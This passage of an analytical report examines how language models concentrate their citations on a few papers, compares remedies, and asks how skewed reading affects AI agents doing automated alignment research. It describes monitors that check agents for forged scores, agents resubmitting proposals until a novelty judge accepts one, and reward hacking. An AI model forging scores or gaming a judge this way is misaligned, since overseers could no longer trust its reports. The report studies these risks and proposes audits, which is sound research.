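The papers that a model never cited are even stronger evidence of a stable preference. A given paper appeared in a quarter of the prompts, and the models cited about a third of the papers they saw. For a model with no favourites, the chance of citing a particular paper in any one prompt is therefore 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. The chance of never citing it in 120 prompts is

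(1 − 1/12)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.00003

This is an upper bound, because the chance would be lower if the model cited more papers in some prompts than in others while keeping the same average. Across all 120 papers, a model equally likely to cite every paper would omit about 0.0035 papers per experiment on average, or about one paper in every 285 repetitions of the whole experiment. The real models each omitted between 2 and 20 papers.

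The formula does not account for papers in a panel competing for the same ten places. To allow for this, Alemohammad and colleagues replaced the models' choices with random ones 4,000 times, keeping the panels and list lengths the same. No repetition left out more than one paper, so the models must have avoided certain papers consistently.

Consistency is what turns preferences into concentration. Alemohammad and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each paper's share of the citations and adding up the squares. They show that the expected excess over random choice is

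excess = *S*(*M*ρ − 1)/*K*²

where *S* is the total strength of the preferences in all the prompts, *M* is the number of prompts, *K* is the total number of citations, and ρ is the fraction of the strength that the prompts have in common. If each prompt produced strong but unrelated preferences, ρ would be 1/120 and the excess would be zero. In the experiment, ρ was between 0.89 and 0.98 after a correction for noise. Each model was applying nearly the same ranking every time.

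The models also largely agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.65 between their preferences. Models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. When a paper appeared in a prompt, all eleven models cited it in 2.5 percent of cases, and in 19 percent, none did. If each model had independently cited a third of the papers in its prompts, these figures would be about 0.0006 percent and 1 percent.

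### Concentration and fame

These results don't prove that the models prefer famous papers, since a model that always chose the same twelve obscure papers would score just as high. All 120 papers also had between 50 and 500 citations, which excludes both neglected work and classics. A test of popularity bias would have to compare how often the models chose each paper with its real citation count, across a much wider range of counts.

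The models responded mostly to the text. When the researchers moved each title and abstract to another record and left the surnames, years and positions in place, about 97 percent of GPT-5 mini's preference moved with the text. Rewording the abstracts made almost no difference. The models tended to favour papers on core methods, such as "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features", over papers on applications, such as one on 3D object detection. The invented surnames accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, but the researchers couldn't find why the model favoured some surnames over others.

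A model might still recognize a well-known paper from a reworded abstract. Later rounds of the experiment partly check for this, because they included papers that models had written in earlier rounds, which had no reputation to recognize. The models' choices among these papers were still more concentrated than chance, so choices can be concentrated even when the papers aren't famous. But the correlation between models fell from 0.68 for real papers to 0.20 for generated ones, so part of the shared preference may come from what models learned about real papers in training. The correlation could also have fallen because the generated papers were more alike, as the models distinguished less sharply among them.

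Eight specialists completed 53 of the prompts as a test of whether the models agreed because some of the papers were better. The specialists' twelve most cited papers received 18.9 percent of their citations, almost exactly the 18.7 percent expected by chance. (The chance figure is higher than before because random choices are spread less evenly across papers when there are fewer prompts.) The models' shares on the same prompts were 24.5 to 31.9 percent. The specialists had only selected papers, while the models had written whole texts, but the difference remained when the models only listed their choices.

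The expert results are weak evidence against the quality explanation. One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, and that person's choices were also no more concentrated than chance, so the overall result isn't just different tastes cancelling out. But a careless annotator would produce the same result. When the researchers split the experts' prompts in half, the preferences in one half barely predicted those in the other (reliability 0.03). It would be surprising for specialists to have such unstable opinions about papers in their own field.

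The task may partly explain the skew. The topic was "knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning", so nearly every paper was relevant and the experts had little reason to choose one over another. Favouring papers on core methods is reasonable in a ten-reference overview of such a broad topic. A narrower topic, with several experts completing every prompt, would be a much better test of whether the models' preference is a fault.

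### What happens when models cite model-written papers

Alemohammad and colleagues repeated the task for eleven more rounds with eight OpenAI and Google models. They left out the Claude models, which kept exceeding the limit of ten references. After each round they added the 120 newly written papers to the pool, so real papers made up a twelfth of the pool by the end.

The models cited 33 percent of the real papers they saw in the first round and 63 percent in the last. But so few real papers still appeared that their share of all citations fell to 15.6 percent, about twice their share of the pool.

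A fixed preference can produce this rise. Suppose a model picks one of three papers and gives every real paper twice the weight of a generated one. If all three are real, each has a 1/3 chance. If only one is real, its chance is 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or 1/2. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by comparing panels within the same round. Each additional real paper in a panel lowered a real paper's chance of citation by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the model, though the effect was too small to be statistically clear for two of the eight models.

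Unlike in Price's urn, a citation in this process didn't make a paper more likely to appear again, though it would in real searches that rank by citation count. The experiment also can't show how much of the rise came from rarity, since the generated papers may have been worse than the real ones and their quality may have changed from round to round.

### Comparing the remedies

A remedy should reduce skew without making the references less relevant. Researchers often measure relevance by how closely a model's reference list matches a human author's, but this can overstate the loss of relevance. If a model replaces a paper by the author's colleague with an equally useful paper by a stranger, the match gets worse even though the list is just as useful to the reader.

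Better access has the strongest evidence, at least for reducing omissions. In the Spanish plume test, a library login nearly doubled what Codex found and raised Claude Code's total fivefold, with no apparent loss of relevance. This remedy requires subscriptions and permission for automated reading. But access can't correct a model's preference among papers it has already found.

Telling a model to ignore prestige is easy but unreliable. In the *Authority Bias* experiment, a mild instruction to do so made the choices of all three leading commercial models more sensitive to prestige. The instruction mentioned fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts but apparently not venues, which had been the strongest influence in the pilot. Instructions also reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations much more than they reduced its effect on their choices, so an auditor who read only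 the explanations would overestimate the improvement.

It is safer to hide the details while the model chooses and have software add them back afterwards. This keeps the topical information but removes the venue, which can be a useful clue that a paper has passed peer review. A developer can also stop the search tool from ranking by citation count. This may not reduce relevance, since adding citation counts generally worsened the match with human reviews in the citation-recommendation experiment described earlier.

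Hiding signs of prestige can achieve only so much, because the models in Alemohammad and colleagues' study agreed on favourites without seeing any such signs. This agreement also limits the benefit of combining models. Two random lists of ten from the 120 papers would share 0.83 papers on average, and two lists from a typical model shared about 0.5 more than that. An equal mixture of all eleven models still had 72 percent of this excess. The best mixture, which used only the three models whose choices were least concentrated, had 55 percent. The best single model had 60 percent, so using that model alone achieves most of the benefit.

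The study didn't measure how much mixing reduces relevance. The least concentrated models were generally older or smaller, and may be worse at judging papers. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest top-decile share in this test, had the highest fabrication rate in Naser's test without search. When it had a list of papers, it almost never cited anything outside it, so a developer who chose it to reduce concentration should also restrict it to retrieved papers.

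Allowing more references appeared to remove the excess. In pilot runs without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were indistinguishable from random ones. This is mostly because a model that cites 25 papers out of 30 has to include most of its less favoured ones, and even a favourite can be cited at most 1.2 times as often as the average paper. The invented review would need more than 300 references to cite the same proportion of its 400 candidates, and many of them would add little. A limit of 15 or 20 would be a more practical test.

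Reranking means having a language model reorder search results before choosing from them. *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026) proposes this for a dataset search tool trained on citations in publications, which tends to favour popular datasets. It argues that a language model can partly correct this bias by using general knowledge to judge suitability. Reranking may improve relevance, but the model could also introduce its own biases, and it can't recover datasets missing from the search results.

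Training can improve relevance too. Huang and colleagues trained ReCite, a system built on small models, to identify why a sentence needs a citation, search for candidates and try again if none supports the claim. They tested it on 200 paragraphs from published papers with the citations removed. ReCite scored 39.2 percent for restoring the citations, on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the best competing model scored 33.1 percent.

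Most of that gain seems to come from finding where citations belong. ReCite scored 89.7 percent for finding the right positions, against 77.3 percent for the competing model. Dividing the overall scores by these figures suggests that each system chose the human author's paper in about 43 or 44 percent of the positions it found. That is a good result for a much smaller model, but it isn't evidence that training reduced skew. ReCite was trained on human reference lists, which already favour popular work, and its search results include citation counts.

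Quotas for little-cited work would address skew directly. Alemohammad and colleagues note that no one has yet tested the effect of deliberately showing models more of the papers they neglect. A quota would go further by constraining the final list itself. To match the human share of 22 percent, the invented review would have to replace 14 of its 35 most popular papers, leaving 21. At 1.6 claims per reference, this would affect about 22 claim-citation pairs. If the replacements supported only half of the claims they were cited for, instead of the usual three quarters, the review's support rate would fall by about 3.5 percentage points.

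A developer could avoid most of that loss by replacing a popular paper only when a less cited one supports the claim equally well, though there might not be 14 suitable replacements. The rule would also need an exception for popular papers that introduced an idea, because replacing those would take credit from the people who earned it.

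## What skewed citation does to automated alignment research

Automated alignment researchers are AI agents that propose, run and report experiments on making AI systems behave as intended. They read earlier work to decide what to try, so a skewed reading list could affect their results as well as who gets credit.

### How the agents use the literature

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic that worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking. For each failure, four "librarian" agents search the web and write a shared survey of methods. One covers general safety training, another the particular failure, including its canonical papers, a third its causes and measurement, and the fourth recent work in neighbouring areas.

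Five research agents then read the survey, search the web again and each choose a method. Each agent writes a "mini-paper" that explains its method and compares it with at least five cited works, then trains a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scores the result. The agents post their scores and code to a shared board, where the others can build on them, and repeat the process for up to 48 hours.

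On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

headroom closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.7 has closed a quarter of its headroom. The overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve one of them scores zero.

The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven failures that the humans worked on. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150.

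### Whether anyone checks the references

The system has several monitors, but Chen and colleagues don't describe any that check references. One checks the code for banned data and banned use of larger models. Another compares the mini-paper with the code, and a third checks the record of each agent's work for cheating, such as forged scores. The human researchers faced a stricter check, because a second expert reviewed each of their ideas for "grounding in the cited work", among other things. The agents wrote 1,601 mini-papers, which together must contain at least 8,005 references.

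At least one of these references is wrong. The mini-paper for the best deception method cites "Behavioural Consistency Training" by "Chua & Evans (2025)", but the preprint number beside it belongs to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024). That paper has seven authors, none of them named Evans. The mini-paper describes the method fairly, so it cites a real paper with the wrong title, year and authors, and leaves six of the authors uncredited. The best human idea for the same failure cites the same paper correctly.

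The survey's format may encourage such errors. An entry is a guide to reproducing a method, with a summary, a training recipe and a source line. In the one entry that Chen and colleagues print, the source line gives two preprint numbers, without authors or titles, and a company's post. An agent citing those preprints would have to look up the authors or supply them from memory. The printed entry concerns other papers, so this is only a possible explanation for the deception error.

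A mini-paper on sycophancy cites "Bowman et al. (2022)" as a reason to train general dispositions and not behaviour on specific tasks. The only matching work in the study's own reference list is *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), in which people answered questions with help from a fallible AI assistant. The paper may still contain a passage that supports the claim, so an auditor would have to read it before calling the citation an error.

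These examples can't establish an error rate. Chen and colleagues report no audit of their agents' references, and neither does an earlier Anthropic study of automated alignment research.

### Four possible harms

A wrong reference doesn't stop a training method from working. The method that cited "Chua & Evans" closed 82 percent of the headroom on the deception benchmarks. Skewed citation would have to do its damage in other ways, and each of them depends on at least one step that no one has measured in these systems:

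| Possible harm | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected approaches | The agents' methods cluster in a few families | Popular papers cause the clustering, and better methods go untried |
| False claims of novelty | In other tests, models often fail to credit a relevant earlier paper | The agents' mini-papers do the same |
| Errors shared across agents | In other tests, different models favour many of the same papers | One misreading spreads through a body of safety research |
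| Lost credit for forum posts | Much alignment writing is not in the form of papers | Agents credit later papers for ideas that appeared on forums |

### Whether well-known methods crowd out others

For most failures, the agents settled on one approach. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a well-known 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature.

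The experiment measured the convergence but didn't test that explanation. A test would compare the citation counts of the papers the agents used with those of relevant papers they passed over. Its rules also narrowed the agents' choice of methods. Agents couldn't use a stronger model to write training data, which pushed them towards using the target model's own answers. Reinforcement learning was rare because each method had only one GPU and half an hour.

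The agents also switched from imitating good answers to preference optimization on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, once preference optimization scored better. Methods within a broad category can also differ in useful ways. Nearly all the sycophancy methods belonged to one family, but 74 percent also used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal states in a chosen direction. In a separate run that excluded steering and several other techniques, the best score was 18.7 percent, compared with 26.4 percent in the unrestricted run.

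Experienced human researchers seem to have relied on known work about as much as the agents did. The best human and agent ideas for deception had the same core mechanism. On a 100-point novelty scale, AI judges gave the agents' winning methods 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and the human ideas 36 and 41, though these scores cover only two alignment failures.

If the survey steers the agents, its omissions could matter. Chen and colleagues tested the survey's value on sycophancy by running the system without internet access, with and without a survey prepared in advance. It scored 29.4 percent with the survey and 20.7 percent without. The normal system, which had both a survey and internet access, scored 23.3 percent. Internet access is unlikely to have made the agents six points worse, so much of the nine-point gap could be chance too. Each figure comes from a single run, and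 Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs differed by more than these gaps.

### What a narrow search costs

To measure the diversity of the agents' ideas, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into families and calculated the Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is each family's share of recent methods. With eight families in equal use, *H* is 3 bits. If 92 percent of methods belong to one family and the rest to one other, it is about 0.4 bits.

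Across the ten failures, diversity stayed flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising, and Chen and colleagues conclude that broad exploration isn't associated with better performance. The comparison over time is weak evidence for this, because they plotted the best score so far, which can never fall. A team could lose good ideas by narrowing its search and still produce a similar curve.

Their experiment with starting ideas is more informative. Of 21 five-agent teams working on jailbreaks, seven received no human idea, seven received one shared idea, and seven received a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas started with more diversity (1.9 bits, versus 1.5 for teams with one idea), but lost that advantage within about 20 methods. All three groups ended near 0.4 bits, with scores too close to tell apart. Early variety therefore didn't help, but the experiment can't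 show whether lasting variety would have.

In another test, on sycophancy and power seeking, agents could train a method only if an AI judge rated it sufficiently surprising. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 and from 42 to 66, respectively. Much of that increase was built into the test, since the judge rejected any method with a surprise score of 60 or less. But the requirement didn't hurt benchmark performance, which improved on sycophancy and stayed about the same on power seeking.

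The results were mixed in Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. The novel power-seeking method was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel sycophancy method was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. The test used one run per failure, so it shows that good unconventional methods exist but not how often agents would find them.

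An earlier Anthropic study found a clearer benefit from variety. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (result − weak model's score)/(score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. A team of nine agents reached 0.97 in five days.

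One team's agents each began with a different, loosely worded research direction. Another team of nine had no assigned directions, and its ideas soon narrowed to a few approaches, such as self-training. The team with different directions improved faster and finished higher. Giving agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse in preliminary runs, partly because those ideas were also heavily skewed towards self-training.

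Several differences could explain why starting points helped in one study but not in the other. Wen and colleagues gave their agents vague directions on an open problem, and the agents' approaches stayed varied. In the later study, agents received complete proposals for well-studied failures and soon converged. Wen and colleagues also seem to have compared only one team of each kind, so their result may be partly due to chance.

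*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on a larger scale, though not about alignment. Agents built on six models used literature published up to 2025 to write research proposals in four areas, including automated research. The researchers compared these proposals with papers that people published in 2026. They measured citation diversity as the number of different papers cited divided by the total number of citations, with a penalty for proposals that cited too few. In automated research, five of the six models scored between 5.5 and 12.1 percent when they had no assigned topic, and between 20.2 and 33.4 percent when each proposal had one.

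Assigning topics is thus an easy way to broaden what agents read, but it doesn't guarantee better research. It barely brought the agents' ideas closer to those that people pursued. Across the whole study, the agents reached about 26 percent of the human level for matching the cited literature and 18 percent for matching ideas.

Unusual ideas also weren't usually good ideas that people had missed. Reviewers who didn't know which documents came from AI rated each idea's chance of success on a 100-point scale. AI proposals that resembled a human paper scored 15 points below the papers they matched, while those with no human counterpart scored 26 points below human papers with no AI counterpart. These agents only wrote proposals, whereas Anthropic's agents could test a strange idea and drop it if it failed.

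There is little evidence so far that narrow reading does much harm when agents work on failures that have good benchmarks. The case for giving agents different starting points is stronger on open problems. However, none of these experiments varied the popularity of the agents' source papers while holding their relevance fixed.

### When agents present old ideas as new

Every mini-paper has to position its method against the works it cites, so it at least implies that the method differs in some way. In the tests by Du and colleagues described earlier, models often failed to credit a paper even when they recognised its relevance. Whether Anthropic's agents make the same mistake is unknown.

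The novelty filter could make the problem worse. An agent could keep submitting proposals until the judge accepted one, and the judge could only compare them with work that it managed to find. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts an old idea 5 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. After 14 attempts with old ideas, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51 percent

Agents that learn which descriptions pass could do better than this. The filter is a reasonable way to push a search into new areas, but passing the judge is poor evidence that an idea is original.

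A refutation search is a more direct check. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system of 23 specialist agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper. The system's literature agent treats the central claim as already known and searches for evidence that it is. It labels each claim as open, partly known, known, or known in an equivalent form. If the claim is known, the system must reformulate it or explain why the earlier result doesn't cover it.

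A refutation search has to keep looking for a paper that would defeat the claim, including papers that use different terms for the same idea, whereas an ordinary literature search can stop once it has found enough related papers to fill a section. Even so, a label of "open" means only that the search found no such paper. Abdelmoneum and colleagues do not report how often their search succeeds, and they leave responsibility for novelty and faithful citation with human researchers.

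### Errors that agents share

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could make an unsafe AI system look safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. One concern is that the agents' errors will be correlated, because copies of one model share weights and training data, and may also share methods and assumptions. A safety assessment that treats the agents' papers as independent evidence will be overconfident.

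A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the chance that a model is dangerous starts at 50 percent, and ten papers each find evidence that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose all ten depend on the same theory of model behaviour. If there is still a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are uninformative, the risk is

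0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5 percent

which is about 50 times as high. Every paper could report its results accurately, and the combined assessment would still be wrong.

Skewed citation can spread such errors. If a survey entry misstates a paper's result, all five agents may build on it, and their mini-papers will look like five separate endorsements. Using models from several companies would help less than it might seem, because different models tend to favour many of the same papers.

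Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent choose a few key papers for the final assessment, which would leave fewer correlations to model. But the result would then depend on the agent's choice, and an agent that favours highly cited work could leave out the obscure paper that challenges the shared theory.

Bowkis and colleagues make an argument but don't measure how often this happens. Chen and colleagues point out that their setting is safer because they use benchmarks to judge whether a method works. A misread paper might waste an agent's time, but it can't raise the score by itself. Researchers don't have this safeguard for questions without a good test, such as how much benchmark results reveal about an AI system's behaviour after release, so they have to rely much more on the literature.

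Keeping some agents apart may reduce shared errors. Abdelmoneum and colleagues found that when their theory and experiment agents shared too much context, the agents inherited each other's blind spots, so the two now exchange information only at set points. This is the developers' experience, not a controlled result. Isolation can also lower performance. In the sycophancy test, Anthropic's agents scored 17.1 percent without their shared board and 23.3 percent with it, though these were also single runs.

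### Ideas first published on forums

Alignment researchers publish much of their work on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and personal blogs. An older collection of alignment writing contains 6,062 items, not counting LessWrong's general discussion. Of these, 2,138 are Alignment Forum posts, 1,326 come from blogs and personal websites, and only 707 are arXiv papers. The rest are mostly wiki entries, transcripts, newsletter summaries and manuscripts hosted elsewhere.

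Citation databases would miss 82 percent of this collection if they covered all its papers, manuscripts and books but nothing else. Leaving out the wikis, transcripts and newsletters, which often restate other work, lowers the figure to 76 percent. Both figures count each post as one item, even if it is a brief comment or an early version of a later paper. They also depend on which sites the people who built the collection chose to include. A database search could therefore miss a lot of alignment writing, but these figures don't measure what share of original sources it would miss.

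Google Scholar has listed some forum posts, although under the wrong titles. Some researchers turn their posts into papers, which makes the work easier to find and lets it collect citations. But one researcher logged 89 hours on a conversion and thought the true total was closer to 150.

Forum posts can contain ideas that later papers rely on. Bowkis and colleagues credit the problem of correlated uncertainty to earlier discussions, including a 2020 Alignment Forum post by Paul Christiano. A system that searched only for papers could easily credit Bowkis and colleagues instead. Chen and colleagues took some of their tests for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) from an Alignment Forum post, which they cite. About one in eight of their references is a forum post, blog, technical report or web page.

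The agents can search the open web, and the printed survey entry includes a company's post. But the 12 references in the two mini-papers that Chen and colleagues print all appear to be to papers. The best human deception idea cites nine works, all preprints, so these references don't show that the agents neglect forums more than people do. The loss of credit is plausible, but no one has measured it here.

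The harm would also depend on whether a post's authors later publish a paper on the same idea. If they do, and an agent cites that paper, the right people still get credit. An auditor therefore can't measure the harm just by counting references to forum posts.

### Designing an audit

Anthropic's 1,601 mini-papers would be a good place to start, since each has a fixed text that the agent wrote before seeing its results. The auditor could begin by estimating how many references are fabricated. The number of independently sampled references needed is

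*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²

where *p* is the expected rate and *e* is the margin of error for a 95 percent interval. For a rate of 3 percent and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97/0.01², or about 1,118 references. If the rate turned out to be 10 percent, the same sample would give a margin of about 1.8 points.

References from one mini-paper are not fully independent, because an agent that invents one may invent several. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

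1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of references taken from each mini-paper, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same mini-paper. With five references each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4, and the audit needs about 1,566 references. Taking one reference from each of 1,118 mini-papers avoids this problem.

Shared surveys still affect the auditor's sample, because agents working on the same failure read the same survey and can copy the same error from it. If the auditor draws about 112 references for each of the ten failures, even a correlation of 0.05 between errors within a failure multiplies the variance by 6.55. The 1,118 references would then give only as much precision as about 171 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow to 2.6 points. To learn how such a system usually behaves, the auditor would need more runs with separate surveys, not just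 more references from the same runs.

The auditor should search forum archives as well as databases before calling a reference fabricated, since references to forum posts are often wrongly flagged. One work may also have several titles. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is a blog version of the August study and has a bolder title than the paper. The titles are too different to match at the 0.9 similarity threshold that Sakai and colleagues used. The auditor should record both versions as one study but check each claim against the version the agent cited.

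For each error, the auditor should also find where it entered. If the survey entry has the wrong authors, correcting it could fix many mini-papers at once. If the entry is right and the mini-paper is wrong, the research agent needs a reference checker. The auditor should run the support check and the first-source test on a subset of the references, including some for ideas that first appeared on forums.

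The 30 human ideas in the study are an imperfect baseline. At five references each, they would provide only 150 references, and even if none contained errors, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the human error rate would be about 2 percent. The researchers could also use AI to search for papers and write up their ideas, and their submissions had already passed an expert review.

Next, the auditor should list every claim of novelty and search for earlier work that refutes it. The search should use several descriptions of the idea and cover forums and blogs. A model other than the one that wrote the mini-paper should run the search, and a specialist should decide whether the earlier work covers the claim. The research agents shouldn't be able to see the verdicts and keep resubmitting until they pass, or they would learn to get past the search.

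The auditor also needs to know how often the search misses old ideas, and can estimate this by planting some ideas with known earlier sources, including obscure papers and forum posts. Suppose the search finds the source for 80 percent of these. If it then finds earlier sources for 60 of 100 ideas claimed as new, and all 60 matches are correct, about 60/0.8 = 75 of the 100 are probably old. About 15 of the 40 that seemed new would be old too. This estimate assumes that the planted ideas are as hard to trace as the ideas being audited.

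Testing whether skewed reading makes the research worse would take an experiment, because an audit of finished mini-papers can't show it. Researchers could randomly give some teams the usual survey and others a survey of equal length and relevance with more little-cited papers and forum posts. They would then compare the teams' methods on held-out test scores, diversity and attribution. If scores had a standard deviation of 6 points across repeated runs (an invented figure), an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point difference would require about 16 runs per group.

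At the $4 per agent-hour that Chen and colleagues report, 32 runs, each with five agents working for 48 hours, would cost about $31,000, not counting the GPUs. An AI company could afford that, and the runs would test the link between popular literature and neglected methods, which the existing studies have not tested directly.
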